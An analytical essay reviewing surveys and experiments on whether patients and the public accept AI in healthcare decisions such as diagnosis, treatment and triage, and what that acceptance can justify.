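Supporters of the proportionality principle can appeal to patients' wishes as well as to ethics and law. Most studies find that people want a person to tell them they are dying, as one might expect. It is doubtful that people would let a computer sort a queue, because when researchers in Germany asked hospital patients, few wanted AI to sort them.

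### Patients in Aachen

Baldus, Wiesmann and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ views on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 198 adults with MRI appointments at Aachen's university hospital between December 2022 and October 2023. They revised their paper questionnaire after the first 37 patients, so only 161 saw the item about particular uses of AI. The item read "I am in favour of the use of artificial intelligence in the following areas", and patients could tick as many areas as they liked.

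| Area | Patients in favour |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 87.2% |
| Therapy (either of the next two) | 73.1% |
| Support during procedures | 64.7% |
| Treatment decisions | 54.5% |
| Triage (either of the next two) | 28.2% |
| Order of patients | 25.0% |
| Selection of patients | 17.3% |
| None of these | 10.3% |

"Therapy" here means medical treatment in general, so the 73.1 per cent figure does not measure views on psychotherapy. The item also did not cover breaking bad news or talking about death. It therefore tests only half of the proportionality principle, and the results count against that half, because patients were about twice as likely to want AI in decisions about treatment as in deciding the order of patients.

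General dislike of AI does not explain this reluctance, since 69 of the 95 patients who favoured AI in medicine overall did not want it used for triage. Baldus and colleagues suspect that people are unsure how both triage and AI work, and that the two doubts reinforce each other. They cite an earlier survey in which about a third of respondents did not know why some emergency patients saw a doctor before others who had arrived earlier. Patients who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more willing to allow it in triage, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

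The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. It began in December 2022, the month when Germany's rule on who would get intensive care in a pandemic came into force, so "selection of patients" may have made respondents think more of who gets the last ventilator than of who is seen first in a waiting room. Some patients may also have left boxes blank because they were unsure, as 36 per cent chose "I don't know" when asked about AI in medicine generally. The figures are therefore better evidence of low support than of firm opposition.

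Other German patients gave nearly the opposite answer. *Patients' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care* (Gundlack, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups held with 35 patients between June 2022 and March 2023. Participants named triage as a promising use of AI, along with managing beds and operating theatres, but rejected it for psychotherapy and for telling people about serious illness. This almost exactly matches the division made by the proportionality principle. Focus groups can't measure how many people hold a view, so these findings don't overturn the Aachen figures, but they suggest that triage sounds more acceptable when it is treated as a matter of logistics.

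### How much human control is worth

*Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger German experiment that tested which features of an AI system make people accept it. The researchers asked 3,030 people to imagine a municipal hospital that uses AI to ease its doctors' workload. Each person read one description about diagnosis and one about treatment. The descriptions randomly varied who made the decisions, how often the AI was wrong compared with doctors, whether doctors could trace and monitor its work, and how costs changed. The table shows how much each feature changed average support for AI in diagnosis, on a seven-point scale. The results for treatment were very similar.

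| Feature of the AI | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong less often than doctors | Wrong equally often | +0.70 |
| Wrong more often than doctors | Wrong equally often | −0.78 |
| Doctors cannot trace its decisions and nobody monitors it | Traceable and constantly monitored | −0.86 |
| Costs double over ten years | Costs stay the same | −0.47 |
| AI decides alone and tells the patients | Doctors decide and tell the patients | −0.41 |

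The statistical model adds these effects together. An AI that decides alone but makes fewer mistakes than doctors would gain 0.70 points for accuracy and lose 0.41 for working without supervision. It would therefore be 0.29 points more popular than an AI that works under doctors and is no more accurate than they are. These figures suggest that people would give up some human control in return for accuracy.

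The wording probably makes human control look less important than it is, though. The transparency feature, which had the largest single effect in the table, included monitoring by people. The last row also changes both who decides and who tells the patient, so respondents could not show that they would accept a computer's diagnosis but want to hear it from a doctor.

Kühne and colleagues also describe a Danish experiment in which about 1,000 people chose between imaginary hospitals. They cared most about whether physicians kept ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment planning, and less about whether anyone could explain the system or had tested it for discrimination. This need not conflict with the German result. People may care more about who is responsible for a decision than about who makes it, and a doctor can be responsible for a decision that software largely made.

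Respondents to a Dutch survey were more pessimistic. Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026), in *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, analysed answers from 3,915 members of a panel chosen to represent the population. Respondents rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), separate statements that more automated decision-making in health care will be risky, helpful and fairer. The average rating was 4.82 for risky, 3.51 for helpful and 3.10 for fairer. The midpoint is 4, so on average people tended to agree that it will be risky and to disagree that it will be helpful or fairer.

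None of the statements mentioned a task, a doctor or an error rate, so respondents had to imagine these. People can also call something risky and still accept it, as patients do when they agree to an operation. Respondents who were more familiar with AI tended to find automated decisions both more helpful and riskier.

People who trusted physicians to tell AI-generated content from human work were somewhat more likely to expect automated decisions to be helpful and fairer. Westerbeek and colleagues interpret this to mean that the public relies on clinicians to oversee the technology. That is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence, since the associations were weak and recognising AI-generated content is a different skill from overruling a bad risk score. The figures may also become outdated quickly, because respondents almost never used chatbots for health questions and the few who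 did saw less risk in automated decisions.

### Teachers, prisoners and vaccines

In *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations*, Lünich and Kieslich (2021) asked people to judge a particular ranking, which none of these large surveys did. They ran the study in March and April 2021, when vaccines were still scarce in Germany. The 1,602 participants were on average undecided about using computers to distribute the vaccine, with a mean of 2.88 on a five-point scale. The researchers then told each participant that either a computer system or Germany's standing vaccination commission had drawn up a plan that put either teachers or prisoners first.

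Teachers and prisoners both ran a high risk of infection, but participants much preferred early vaccination for teachers. When prisoners came first, participants rated the decision 0.66 points less legitimate on a five-point scale. Ratings fell about as much among people who trusted the decision-maker as among people who didn't, whether the computer or the commission decided. Lünich and Kieslich had expected trust to reduce the drop.

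Real vaccine algorithms had meanwhile given people better reasons to object. In December 2020, junior doctors protested after Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm that gave few of the first doses to front-line doctors. It considered employees' ages, which favoured the youngest and oldest staff, but not their exposure to COVID-19 patients.

Bavaria's booking system ranked people by age. To include younger people at high risk, such as medical staff, it gave each of them a random age between 80 and 100. In whole years, 20 of those 21 ages are above 80, so each younger person had about a 95 per cent chance of ranking ahead of someone who was actually 80. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and officials had to contact them by hand. In both places, the software correctly applied a bad rule that people had written.

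### The earlier experiments

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) describes a series of experiments in which people were less likely to use health care from an automated provider and would pay less for it. Longoni and colleagues proposed that this was because of "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is special about one's own case. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted more. The researchers reported that the resistance disappeared when the care seemed personalised, when it was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

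Critics reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human when the two providers had performed equally well, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew that it performed better. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They described resistance as one of several considerations, which people weigh against others such as cost and performance. This fits well with the German experiment, in which greater accuracy more than made up for the loss of human control.

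*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked machines making morally relevant decisions in all four areas, partly because they believed machines cannot fully think or feel. They disliked it even when the decision turned out well.

Later work confirms this only in part. The preference for AI as an adviser appears almost everywhere. But participants in the vaccine experiment were only lukewarm about the computer, whereas they should have reacted strongly against it if putting one group ahead of another is a moral decision. Many people's ideas of what a machine can think or understand have presumably also changed since 2018.

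### The reasons people give

In June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Frost, Aquino and colleagues held eight online discussion groups with 47 Australians for *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025). Participants welcomed AI as a source of information but did not want it to make decisions. They thought it could, for example, shorten a long search for a diagnosis. But one participant imagined software declaring a cancer not worth treating and said, "I don't want that decision made by a machine."

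One of their weaker arguments came from a man who had heard from a doctor that patients who say "I feel bad" usually have a heart problem. He doubted that a system built on data would detect this pattern, but a model trained on enough consultations probably could. Another participant described a surgeon who called off an operation because the hospital insisted on a cheaper part that would have harmed the patient, and asked what a machine would have done. This argument is much stronger, because the surgeon protected the patient by defying the hospital, and a hospital is unlikely to buy software that would override its decisions.

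*Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 159 people in Michigan who took part in several hours of briefing and discussion in 2024. Participants hoped AI would cut waiting times (one had waited five hours to get into an emergency department) and help with scheduling and insurance claims. They wanted patients and clinicians to make the final decisions about care, and they wanted a person to deliver bad news.

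This may be weaker support for the proportionality principle than it looks, because "claims processing" probably made people think of paperwork, not of cases like Cigna, where software that sorted claims led to bulk refusals. Likewise, someone who hopes AI will shorten the queue has not necessarily agreed to wait longer so that a sicker patient can go first.

People's experience of human staff also affects what they want from a machine. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) questioned 20 people in the UK, 17 of whom placed themselves in a minority or marginalised group. The researchers used the example of DAISY, an emergency triage robot that some of the participants had helped to develop. Patients enter their symptoms on a tablet, devices measure their vital signs, and a clinician approves or changes the robot's suggestions.

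Several participants feared that such a system would dismiss them because of their accent or the way they told their story. Some said human staff had already disbelieved them, and one young person expected the robot to do better. Two thought they might face less judgement from a machine, and some of the German focus group participants thought shameful subjects might be easier to raise with AI. A woman whose doctor has dismissed her pain may have good reason to prefer such a system.

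### Why the answers conflict

The largest gap is between Aachen, where 17.3 per cent favoured AI for selecting patients, and the British liver survey, where 69.2 per cent found it acceptable for allocating organs. Part of the gap comes from the questions asked, because people can find a use of AI acceptable without favouring it. Most of the British respondents also wanted a committee with the power to overrule the AI.

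The Aachen item did not specify who would make the final decision. For diagnosis, patients could easily picture a radiologist using AI as an aid. In a separate question about diagnosis, 48.2 per cent wanted the doctor to use AI only when unsure, and 33.0 per cent wanted it always included. For triage, they may have pictured a machine sorting people by itself. They might have viewed a tool like TriageGO, which suggests a triage level to a nurse, more favourably.

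The respondents were also in different situations. Few of the British adults can have expected to need a liver, so most were judging a policy for other people. The Aachen patients were in a hospital waiting for a scan and could imagine themselves on the list. Longoni and colleagues found that resistance disappears when the care is for somebody else, which predicts a gap in this direction.

Acceptance of AI may have been so low for triage because patients compete with each other for priority. A better choice of treatment benefits the patient, but a better-ordered queue makes some patients wait longer than before, and nobody knows beforehand whether they will be one of them. High stakes alone cannot explain the low acceptance, because a wrong treatment can also kill and 54.5 per cent accepted AI in treatment decisions.

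Researchers could test these explanations in an emergency department. They could describe the same tool to every patient, randomly vary whether a nurse can overrule it, and ask some patients what they think of it before they learn their place in the queue and others afterwards.

### What acceptance can justify

If most patients do object to AI in triage, their reasons matter. Some may believe that nurses make fewer mistakes, which evidence could correct. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge) found that people resist medical AI partly because it seems like a black box and partly because they wrongly think they understand how human doctors decide. A patient who demands an explanation of an AI's score may never have wondered how the nurse chose a triage level. But another patient might accept that the score is more accurate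 and still want to be ranked by someone who can hear an objection, and better accuracy figures would not change that.

Information also does not always make people more favourable to AI. In the Australian groups, discussion moved both enthusiasts and opponents towards "somewhat support". In Aachen, three quarters of patients mostly or fully agreed that they would be open to AI if their doctor explained it first, but it is easier to agree with this on a form than to accept a low place in a queue.

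Popularity is a particularly poor guide to who should come first. Prisoners were at high risk from the virus because of where they had to live, and a vaccination plan that followed public sympathy would have left them until late. Because a health service has to protect unpopular patients too, public opinion should carry more weight on how a ranking works, including whether people can get reasons for a decision and appeal against it, than on which groups should come first.

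Ignoring people's wishes can do harm even when those wishes rest on a mistake. The liver survey suggested that some people may become less willing to donate their organs. Someone who expects a triage robot to disbelieve them may withhold information or stay at home. Participants in Michigan said they would not fully trust health AI unless people like themselves helped govern it. A hospital could arrange this fairly cheaply.

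Letting each patient choose respects these differences and works well for intimate care, where a woman who does not want to discuss her fears with a chatbot can refuse without affecting anybody else. Individual refusal is least workable in triage, the use that the Aachen patients liked least, because patients share one queue. If a man asks the nurse to rank him without the score, his place still depends on everyone else's scores, and moving him up moves another patient down. A hospital could still give every patient access to a nurse who will listen to an objection and has the authority to change the triage level.
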